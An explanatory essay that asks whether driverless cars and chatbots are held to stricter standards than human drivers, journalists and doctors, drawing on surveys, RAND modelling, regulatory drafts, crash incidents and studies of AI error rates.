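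The lesson lowered people's opinion of their own driving. Those who had read it placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for those who hadn't. They also set a lower standard for human drivers, but their standard for driverless cars did not fall detectably. If people had based that standard on how well they thought they drove, it should have fallen too. One short lesson can't settle the matter, but the experiment suggests that overconfidence explains much of the standard people set for human drivers and little of the extra safety they demand from driverless cars.

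The averages of 79 and 68 include people who had read the lesson, which lowered the standard for human drivers but not for cars. Among people who hadn't read it, the difference must have been somewhat smaller than 11 points.

### Why people ask more of a machine

Shariff and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as or better than a person. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who studied predictions of student performance. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) describes the 2015 finding more narrowly, saying that people lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person when both make comparable errors.

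The car surveys support only the broader meaning, because respondents had not seen the imaginary car make a mistake. The surveys show that people prefer a human driver when both are equally safe, which describes the double standard more than it explains it.

Some evidence suggests that real crashes damage trust in the way the narrower meaning would predict. Every major news organisation covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016, according to the 2017 article by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan. None of the other 40,200 American road deaths that year got as much coverage. In surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, shortly after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. But nobody measured how the same people would have reacted to equal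 publicity about a human driver.

Liu and colleagues tested whether distrust or fear could explain why people find a self-driving car's risk less acceptable than a human driver's. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, and said that it was as safe as human drivers are on average. The students trusted the car less (5.4 against 6.4 out of 10), felt more fear and dread (6.3 against 4.0), and found its risk less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4). Lower trust statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in acceptance, and fear for none of it. In a repeat of the study with 273 Korean students, trust accounted for about two-fifths of the gap and fear again for no detectable part.

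Fear accounted for about three times as much of the gap in the Korean students' willingness to get into the car as trust did. Even when the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, people still rated their fear at 5.4, compared with 3.5 for the human driver. Because each student answered all of the questions in one sitting, the studies can't establish that distrust or fear caused the other answers.

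The students may not have believed the car was as safe as a human driver. If so, asking for extra safety would be a sensible precaution, not a double standard. Phil Koopman made a similar argument in Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, suggesting that the cars be required to be, say, 10 times safer than the average human. Then they would probably still be safer than people even if the safety estimates were badly wrong.

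Liu and colleagues also draw on research since the 1970s that found people tolerate less risk from technologies that are new, hard to control or potentially catastrophic. The car in their student studies had no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers could not intervene. Passengers in an ordinary taxi don't steer either, but the students still preferred the taxi driver. Lack of control may therefore explain why people would rather drive themselves, but it explains less well why they would prefer a taxi driver to a driverless car.

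Betrayal aversion is the tendency to dislike harm more when it comes from something meant to protect people. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff, published in 2003, in which people awarded more damages to victims of a fire caused by a smoke alarm than to victims of one caused by a refrigerator. People also chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and another with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants were willing to take the first, even though its total risk was almost twice as high.

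Companies have promoted driverless cars as a way to save lives, so a fatal crash might feel like a betrayal. Shariff and colleagues therefore think the industry should talk less about safety and more about convenience. None of their three studies tested this. A direct test would describe the same crash to all participants but tell only some that the company had advertised the car as a safety improvement.

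### Have people changed their minds?

Almost nobody had ridden in a driverless car when Liu and Shariff ran their surveys. In the Science News article, RAND analyst David Groves predicted that opinion would change quickly once people knew others who had been in the cars and "lived to tell the tale". There has been some opportunity for that to happen, since Waymo was operating in 13 American metropolitan areas by September 2026, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

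National opinion of self-driving cars has hardly changed. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports a confidence index of 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis between 2019 and 2025, although they became more comfortable with fully automated trains. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that about six in ten American drivers were still afraid to ride in a self-driving car in 2025, close to the figure from late 2017.

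These polls ask whether people feel comfortable, not how many times safer a car would have to be, so they can't show whether the demand for cars four or five times safer has risen or fallen. Waymo already exceeds the average multiples that Liu and colleagues found for injuries, though its record on deaths is still too short to judge. But a good record can reassure only people who know about it and believe it. In October 2025, 13% of Americans thought fully driverless vehicles were the safest option on the road, down from 18% in 2018, according to James in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*.

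For many people, no level of safety would be enough. Hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* described a March 2026 survey of 2,081 people in which 53% were unwilling to use a robotaxi. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* reported that 42% still refused when told to assume that the cars were 100% safe. Some may have been unable to believe that assumption, while others may like talking to a driver or worry about drivers' jobs.

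### Riders and non-riders

Meanwhile, more people are using the cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reported that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived. Passengers may be switching, though other causes are possible.

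Ridership can grow without most people accepting driverless cars, because a small group can take a lot of rides. In a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, only 5% had recently used a driverless ride service, and most doubted its safety (MyNewsLA, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Ridership also depends on how many cars a company runs and where they may go. Waymo's California rides dipped in the summer of 2026, around the time it stopped using motorways.

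People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults, 5% of whom had ridden in one. Of these riders, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of everyone else (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 and also counted people who were only "somewhat" comfortable. They found that 72% of riders were comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders.

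Americans in general and people who have ridden in a robotaxi also differ on whether they prefer a human or driverless taxi. When YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 to choose between the two at equal cost and convenience, 78% chose the human driver and 9% the driverless taxi. JD Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles*, a summary of a 2024 study, describes one situation in which 77% of people who had already ridden in a robotaxi preferred it at equal cost.

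Riding in a driverless car may change people's minds, but people who already liked the idea were probably also the first to try it. Riders made up about 7% of Batur and Pendyala's sample, so comfortable riders were about 5% of all adults, while comfortable non-riders were nearly 20%. With so many people comfortable without a ride, all of the comfortable riders could have felt that way before their first one. In the same 2024 study, JD Power reported confidence of 20% among the general public and 34% among people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had never ridden in one. This suggests that exposure matters too, although companies may have chosen cities whose residents were already more open to the technology. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question the same people before and after their first ride, ideally with free rides given to a random group.

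Riding in driverless cars could make people more comfortable with them even though national polls have stayed flat, because so few people have ridden in one. If riding caused the entire 51-point difference that Batur and Pendyala found, it would have raised national comfort by less than 4 points.

People seem to want the option of manual control even after riding in a driverless car. About three-quarters of Americans want to be able to take over if something goes wrong, and Batur and Pendyala found that riders want this just as often as non-riders. Driverless taxis don't give passengers this option, which means many of these riders have already taken trips without the control they say they want.

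## How safe should a driverless car have to be before it is allowed on the road?

Half of the people in the South Korean and Chinese surveys would accept driverless cars only if they were more than four times as safe as an acceptable human driver. A government that made this a rule would ban a car three times as safe as that driver. Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have argued that such a strict rule could lead to hundreds of thousands of extra deaths. Their main critics also don't want governments to wait for a near-perfect car, but they argue that a lower average number of deaths is not enough to justify putting a car on the road. Most recent legal standards include some further condition.

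### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared letting consumers use driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They used a simple model, which they documented in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017). It works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how many miles Americans would drive each year without driverless cars, and how much safer ordinary cars would become.
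2. Choose the year in which driverless cars arrive and how quickly they replace ordinary ones.
3. Choose how safe they are on arrival, how quickly they improve, and whether cars already on the road receive the improvements.
4. Adjust the total distance, because people may travel more when they don't have to drive.
5. Work out the deaths in each year and compare them with a future without driverless cars.

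Nobody knew the right inputs for the model, so Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations. In most of them, releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives in the short term than waiting did. Waiting never saved more lives in the long term, and in some combinations it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than people, become about 90% safer by 2035, and cover 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, and the cars cover 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The delay leads to about 520,000 more deaths,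 an average of 26,000 for each year of waiting.

Most of that loss comes from people driving themselves for another 20 years. Slower learning accounts for little of it, since early release makes the cars nearly perfect only about five years sooner.

Kalra and Groves also expected driverless cars to learn from the miles they drive, so delaying their release would slow their improvement. Users of the model enter the rate of improvement themselves. Waiting did about as well as early release only when the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. That looks less implausible now, because Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the IIHS study after only about 50 million driverless miles. But Waymo drove those miles on public roads, so its record shows what a company can learn from a small release, not from testing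 alone.

### How one assumption can reverse the result

Suppose human drivers would kill 100,000 people in each of the next three decades. The number of lives driverless cars save in a decade is then 100,000 × their share of all miles × the reduction in the death rate. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Policy | Decade 1 | Decade 2 | Decade 3 | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20% of miles, 10% safer: 2,000 | 50% of miles, 50% safer: 25,000 | 80% of miles, 90% safer: 72,000 | 99,000 |
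| Wait until 90% safer | None | None | 50% of miles, 90% safer: 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Release now, with a backlash | 20% of miles, 10% safer: 2,000 | 20% of miles, 50% safer: 10,000 | 20% of miles, 90% safer: 18,000 | 30,000 |

Early release saves more than twice as many lives as waiting. The only assumption changed in the last row is that a notorious crash turns the public against the cars, and their share of miles never rises above 20%. Early release then saves fewer lives than waiting.

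The example also shows why waiting does so badly in RAND's model. If a driverless car is safer than the driver it replaces, every mile it takes over saves lives on average. Waiting can save more lives only if early release damages something later, such as public trust. Kalra warned that a backlash could stop the industry and might cause the greatest loss of life. The RAND report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), concedes that requiring cars to be just better than average "may be too permissive given social expectations" and suggests that a middle ground could save the most lives.

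Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

A 10% rule has a practical problem too, which is that nobody could tell when a car had met it. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reproduces a RAND estimate that a fleet 20% less deadly than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that it was better. This assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test succeeds. With d for the true improvement and F for the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the standard formula is:

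miles needed ≈ (1 − d) × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ (d² × F)

Setting d to 0.2 gives the 11 billion miles. Setting it to 0.1 gives about 51 billion, which would take Waymo roughly 250 years at its recent pace of 100 million miles every six months. A large advantage would take far fewer miles to detect, only about 700 million for a fleet 75% less deadly than human drivers. That last figure comes from an exact calculation because the formula is unreliable for so few deaths.

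RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considered an even more permissive policy, which would allow cars on the road while they were still slightly more dangerous than human drivers. In a hypothetical example, cars that were 30% more dangerous for the first decade would cause 6,000 additional deaths in that time, but releasing them early would still save 91,000 lives overall if they later improved as planned. The article also warned that a rule of "at least as good" as people might encourage companies to make their cars only as safe as the rule requires.

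Jonathan Adkins made a similar case in the July 2026 GHSA statement, saying that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard", as it had been for seat belts and airbags. He said officials should judge the cars on millions of miles of data instead of a single viral video. He still wanted safety officials to have the tools to monitor the cars and spot new problems. His comparison with seat belts is imperfect, because a seat belt mainly affects the person wearing it, while a driverless car can also hit people who never chose to use it.

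### Why a lower average may not be enough

Koopman and Widen (2024), an engineer and a University of Miami law professor, agree in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that driverless cars should cause no more harm overall than human drivers. They call this a "positive risk balance", but treat it as only one of several requirements.

One reason is that the total number of deaths doesn't show who is killed. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who imagined a driverless car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It would save 900 lives overall, yet the public might reject it. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes an earlier version of the argument, in which total deaths fall but more cyclists die. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman gives a deliberately extreme case.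 American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light.

The best reply is that banning the car also leads to deaths. In Goodall's example, a ban protects 100 pedestrians but leaves 1,000 car occupants to die. Pedestrians have a special claim because they get none of the benefits of the ride, but it is hard to see why that should outweigh ten times as many deaths. Their claim is a much better reason to fix the car or keep it off certain streets, especially if that can be done quickly. Waymo's own figures also show no such trade-off so far. According to the Department for Transport, the company reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists over 56.7 million miles.

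Koopman and Widen also worry about faults that many cars share. A bad software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it. Almost two years before Waymo's cars stalled across San Francisco, they wrote that a power cut or an overloaded mobile network could affect hundreds of cars at once.

A fault shared by every car in a fleet may add little to the expected number of deaths but still make a good safety record misleading. Suppose a fleet saves 200 lives a year and has a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is ten lives a year, far fewer than the fleet saves. But the fleet has about a 90% chance of going ten years without such an update (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), and its record would then give no sign of the danger. On the other hand, a company can correct a mistake in every car at once, whereas each human driver has to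 learn separately.

Courts judge negligent driving by what the driver did in a particular case, not by how many crashes the driver avoided in the past. Koopman and Widen write that somebody who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They would hold a computer driver to the same rules and make the manufacturer responsible if the car runs a red light and kills someone.

This argument is strong on who should pay or face charges after a crash, but weaker on whether the cars should be on the road. A court can hold a company liable for one death while regulators let its fleet keep driving. The comparison with a human driver's licence is also awkward, because Waymo's fleet has been driving roughly 4 million miles a week and would break some traffic rules even if it drove far better than any person. Koopman acknowledges that nobody has settled how to count violations when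 thousands of cars have, in effect, the same driver.

Even if driverless cars have a convincingly lower average death rate, the computer driver might not be the reason. Koopman and Widen describe a new driverless car with automatic emergency braking that has 10% fewer deaths than the human-driven fleet, most of which lacks it. The braking system could account for the whole improvement, and the computer driver could be making the car less safe. They cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall of a system that needs constant human supervision, in which crashes were an estimated 11% more common with the automation on than off. That result can't be applied directly to a driverless taxi, but it shows why a comparison with similar human-driven cars is better for judging the software, even if a passenger choosing between today's taxis cares more about the cars on offer.

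When Koopman and Widen wrote their paper, driverless taxi companies each claimed perhaps one to three million miles. Americans drove about 74 million miles for each road death, so the companies had driven too little to show any effect on deaths. Waymo has now driven enough to show a large reduction in injuries, but still not enough to show a reduction in deaths.

However, a company can't collect enough evidence about deaths before release. Kalra and Paddock calculated that test fleets would need decades or centuries to gather it, so a rule requiring proof in advance would amount to a ban. Koopman and Widen instead want companies to follow the industry's own safety standards, which require them to look for hazards and reduce them before anyone is hurt. This is a reasonable substitute for missing crash data, though following a good process doesn't guarantee a safe car.

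Koopman proposes minimum requirements that stop short of perfection. Among other things, a driverless car must have a crash rate no worse than that of comparable human-driven vehicles, must not substantially increase the risk to any group, and must be able to avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver. Once a car meets all the requirements, Koopman sees no reason to wait for further improvement.

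Koopman's disagreement with RAND is over a car that greatly reduces deaths but fails one of the other requirements, which he would call unacceptable. Keeping the car off the road would cause few extra deaths if the company can fix the problem in a month, but if the fix takes ten years, the delay could kill many more people than the fault would have.

### Is the human record good enough to copy?

Some critics think that even being clearly safer than human drivers would be a poor achievement. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". The article recommends public transport instead, citing transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) had earlier complained that claims about lives saved by driverless cars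 drew attention away from other ways to make roads safer.

Koopman adds that total deaths can rise even as deaths per mile fall, because cheap robotaxis may encourage people to travel more or to stop using buses and trains. If cars become 10% safer and people travel 12% further in them, deaths rise by 0.8% (0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008). This is a serious objection to releasing cars that are barely safer than human drivers, but much less serious for a car that is 80% safer, since people would have to travel five times as far to cancel out the benefit.

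Better public transport is also a weak reason to ban a safer car, because a ban doesn't create bus routes and many people would keep driving. The choice between public transport and driverless cars matters more when a city decides how to spend money or road space. Robotaxi trips probably reduce risk when they replace driving and increase it when they replace train journeys.

### What the law requires

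Germany's transport ministry published an early official answer in 2017, a set of ethical guidelines for automated driving written by its ethics commission. The guidelines did not include a test that a car could pass or fail. As Koopman and Widen describe them, licensing is justifiable only if the technology promises at least some reduction in harm compared with human driving. If it does, risks that remain technically unavoidable are acceptable. That is close to RAND's 10% policy, but the commission also opposed weighing victims against one another in an unavoidable crash or sacrificing bystanders to protect passengers.

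British law is more demanding. Besides the careful and competent driver standard, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires principles designed to make British roads safer overall with the cars than without them. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves these principles.

In its June 2026 draft, the Department for Transport proposed requiring driverless cars only to match careful and competent drivers. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that inventing one would delay the cars and their benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents had supported the careful and competent standard and 39% had opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

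The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to provide the data, and officials would not have the results when they had to decide. Instead, the draft lists ten principles, including obeying traffic laws, responding to hazards and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. The department assumes that a car that behaves like a careful driver will crash about as often as one. That is plausible, but a car might pass every behavioural test and still fail in a rare situation nobody thought to test.

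The British rules are not yet in operation. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed legislation.

The global rules that the UN forum approved in June 2026 set a similar standard. Companies must also run an audited safety management system, monitor their cars after release, and show that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that the draft global regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of a single performance figure. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale will count as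 adopted unless they object within six months. The Department for Transport expects it to come into force in early 2027.

In the United States, by contrast, no federal regulator has to approve a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it later finds an unreasonable risk. On 31 July 2026 the agency asked for comments on an update to its guidance on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs notes is voluntary.

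| | Required level of safety | When officials check it |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Less harm than human driving | No test set |
| Britain, 2024 Act and 2026 draft | Equivalent to careful and competent drivers, with safer roads overall | Before authorisation, then every year |
| UN rules, 2026 | At least equivalent to a competent and careful driver, with no unreasonable risk | Before approval, with monitoring afterwards |
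| United States, federal | Federal vehicle standards and no unreasonable risk | Mostly after release |

The American recall system deals with specific defects, not overall crash rates. A fleet five times as safe as human drivers may therefore face a recall because it mishandles school buses. Conversely, Koopman points out that if every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the roads could become much more dangerous, but there might be no single defect to justify a recall.

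None of these standards requires near-perfection, so Adkins's complaint fits public reactions better than the law. Britain's standard is not obviously a double standard, since British law already expects human drivers to be careful and competent. Enforcement is stricter for companies, which have to show in advance that their cars will drive well, whereas a person can usually start driving after one short test and continue until caught doing something wrong. But one mistaken approval could put the same faulty software in thousands of cars.

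### Three incidents

Officials' responses to incidents are another test of whether they treat driverless cars too harshly. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's backup driver was reportedly distracted by a phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later, but other companies continued testing in the state.

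The governor acted long before federal investigators published their report, so the initial response was mainly to the death and the video of it. But the investigators found faults that could have caused more deaths. According to Koopman and Widen, Uber's software did not track Herzberg reliably or account for pedestrians crossing outside official crossings, and the company had disabled the car's original emergency brakes. The investigators also found serious weaknesses in Uber's safety culture.

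Prosecutors never charged Uber, but the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received supervised probation. Koopman and Widen use the case to illustrate a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a failure of the whole system.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after an October 2023 crash in which a pedestrian was injured. The department said both that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said that Cruise had not initially disclosed that its car had stopped and then dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted to filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators.

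The car pulled over with someone underneath it because of a software defect that could recur, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The defect alone might have justified a suspension, but the timing suggests that Cruise's conduct mattered a great deal. Regulators need companies to report crashes honestly, particularly when they can't yet judge the cars by their death rate. Waymo continued to operate in the same city throughout.

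In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall for a repeatable defect that had led its cars to pass stopped school buses but had not injured anyone. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 cases that autumn, some of them after the company had updated its software. A human driver who does this can be fined, but the fine doesn't change how thousands of other drivers behave. Waymo could correct its whole fleet with new software, and its cars stayed on the road in the meantime.

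Regulators also did not suspend Waymo's service after either of the two fatal crashes involving its cars in 2025. They have evidently tolerated deaths when they saw no defect in the car and no dishonesty by the company.

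## Are chatbots' mistakes judged more strictly than people's?

Reports about chatbots' mistakes often give the chatbots' error rate but no human error rate for comparison. In three 2026 studies that measured both, the best AI systems made fewer mistakes than people, even on questions picked because chatbots had got them wrong. Experiments also show that people think less of an answer when they believe an AI wrote it. So there is some double standard, although chatbots' mistakes differ from people's in ways that justify some extra strictness.

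### News answers and newspaper stories

One widely reported error rate comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put common news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. One question, according to DW, was "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" Journalists marked about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and whether they separated fact from opinion.

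They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The article *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* treats these issues as errors, but many weren't factual mistakes. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini raised the overall rate considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

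The EBU gave no figure for how often a journalist would have made errors on the same questions. The closest evidence on human error comes from research on newspapers. In 2005 Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, published a large survey of errors in American papers. Researchers mailed questionnaires to 400 news sources in each of 20 local markets and asked them to rate the severity of any errors on a 7-point scale, according to Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007). The sources found errors in 61% of 3,287 stories, an average of 1.36 errors per story, according to a table reproduced by the journalist Jonathan Stray.

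According to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, the 61% is the share of stories with factual or subjective errors, and subjective errors are matters of judgement. Nearly half of the stories had a factual error. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) instead gives 61% as the share with factual inaccuracies.

| | AI assistants, 2025 | American newspapers, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Who looked for errors | Journalists | The stories' own sources |
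| Items checked | About 3,000 answers | 3,287 stories |
| At least one fault of any kind | 81% | 61% |
| Factual faults | 20% (major ones only) | 48% (any) |

Both studies measured the share of individual pieces of news in which knowledgeable people found at least one fault. But the newspaper figure includes small factual errors, while the chatbot figure includes only major ones, which makes newspapers look worse. The replies to Maier's questionnaire may have added to this, because not everyone who received it replied, and people annoyed by a mistake may have been keener to. The table therefore doesn't show that newspapers get facts wrong more than twice as often as chatbots.

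Other differences put the newspapers at a disadvantage in this comparison. People who took part in an event can spot mistakes that an outside journalist would miss, so the EBU's reviewers may have overlooked some of the chatbots' errors. Reporters also have to find out new facts, whereas an assistant mostly summarises what others have published. On the other hand, the reviewers worked for broadcasters that compete with the assistants for readers' attention, and the EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity. The reviewers also knew that they were marking a machine, because the sample contained no human-written answers.

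A fair test would give reporters and chatbots the same questions and sources, then have reviewers judge the mixed answers without knowing who wrote each one. Until somebody runs such a test, the newspaper research shows only that chatbots shouldn't be measured against error-free news. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, by Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, so newspaper errors aren't confined to America.

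The chatbot figures are also getting old, since the journalists reviewed the answers in June and July 2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen by then, from 51% in the first round of research to 37% in the second, according to ASIS International.

### Doctors as the baseline

Medical studies sometimes lack a human baseline too. In April 2026 researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reported that chatbots often mishandled diagnosis. They tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, and medical students scored the answers against a medical manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. A manual is a demanding standard because it contains right answers that a doctor may not remember.

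Microsoft compared its MAI-DxO system with doctors in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-5 model to simulate a panel of physicians who challenge each other's conclusions. Earlier tests often gave the AI a tidy summary and a choice of answers. In this one, the AI and the doctors each had to decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

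The researchers built the test from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 more typical cases from an emergency department. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. In the emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

MAI-DxO's error rates would sound alarming if they were reported without the doctors' scores. It misdiagnosed about one in six difficult cases and one in five emergency cases. The doctors misdiagnosed nearly two-thirds of the difficult cases and more than half of the emergency cases.

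The size of the advantage depends on what the doctors were allowed to use. Microsoft reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. The headline *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) repeats roughly that multiple, but it holds only for doctors without reference materials, who scored 22%. MAI-DxO was 2.3 times as accurate on the difficult cases as doctors who could look things up. On the emergency cases, it was 1.7 times as accurate as physicians.

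The choice of doctors also affects the result. The journal's cases are unusual and confusing, and a generalist who met one in a hospital would normally call in specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that Microsoft didn't test any specialist teams. Microsoft compared a simulated panel with one real doctor working alone. That is reasonable for a patient who would otherwise see only a generalist, but it may exaggerate the benefit for a patient in a large teaching hospital.

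The journal also publishes its cases, so some of them might have been in a model's training data. This is less of a concern for the emergency cases, which came from hospital records, and MAI-DxO still led by 33 points on those.

The doctors and the AI diagnosed simulated cases, which can't show whether a frightened patient would describe the same symptoms to a computer, or whether a correct diagnosis would lead to better treatment. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* says the study will test whether the tool can prioritise patients in emergency waiting rooms.

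Clinicians asked for similar evidence after another study that compared AI with people. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told TechSpot that the model was "possibly ready for prime time", but that nobody knew how to introduce it in a way that improves care. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advised doctors to use such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients.

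Individual doctors never have to pass a trial showing that their patients do better, but they do have to pass exams and spend years treating patients under supervision. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, told Reuters that AI has become very good at getting 100% on multiple-choice medical tests. A hospital study is the nearest equivalent to the supervised years, so it is reasonable to ask for one. Regulators also expect trials of new drugs, which may work in theory and fail in patients. Hospitals would be applying a double standard if the AI did as well as doctors in such a study and they still refused to use it because it made mistakes.

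### Questions that are easy for people

A chatbot that diagnoses rare diseases can still miscount the mugs in a picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions of this kind. They began with chatbot mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions that were simple to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a leading model's wrong answer look absurd.

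The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and this stricter score is the estimated chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each variant in a group four times.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This biases the comparison against chatbots. Suppose a person and a chatbot each get 5% of a thousand everyday questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 50 questions the chatbot missed, the person will get about 95% of them right, while the chatbot will get none right if it repeats its mistakes.

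The way the researchers chose the questions probably lowers the scores even of newer models, including the 16 of the 18 that came out after the questions were collected, because the models tended to fail on the same ones. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 failed the same variant.

Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that people could answer. Four people tried one question from each group, without calculators or web searches, and the researchers kept the group only if at least three answered correctly. People got 90.8% of the remaining questions right. This figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the questions. On all 315 candidate questions, people scored 80.3%.

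Twelve of the 18 models nevertheless scored above 90.8% on a single try. The comparison isn't exact, because the models answered all four variants and people answered only one, but that variant was about as hard for the models as the others. So the best chatbots now make fewer mistakes than people on a test built from easy questions that chatbots had gotten wrong.

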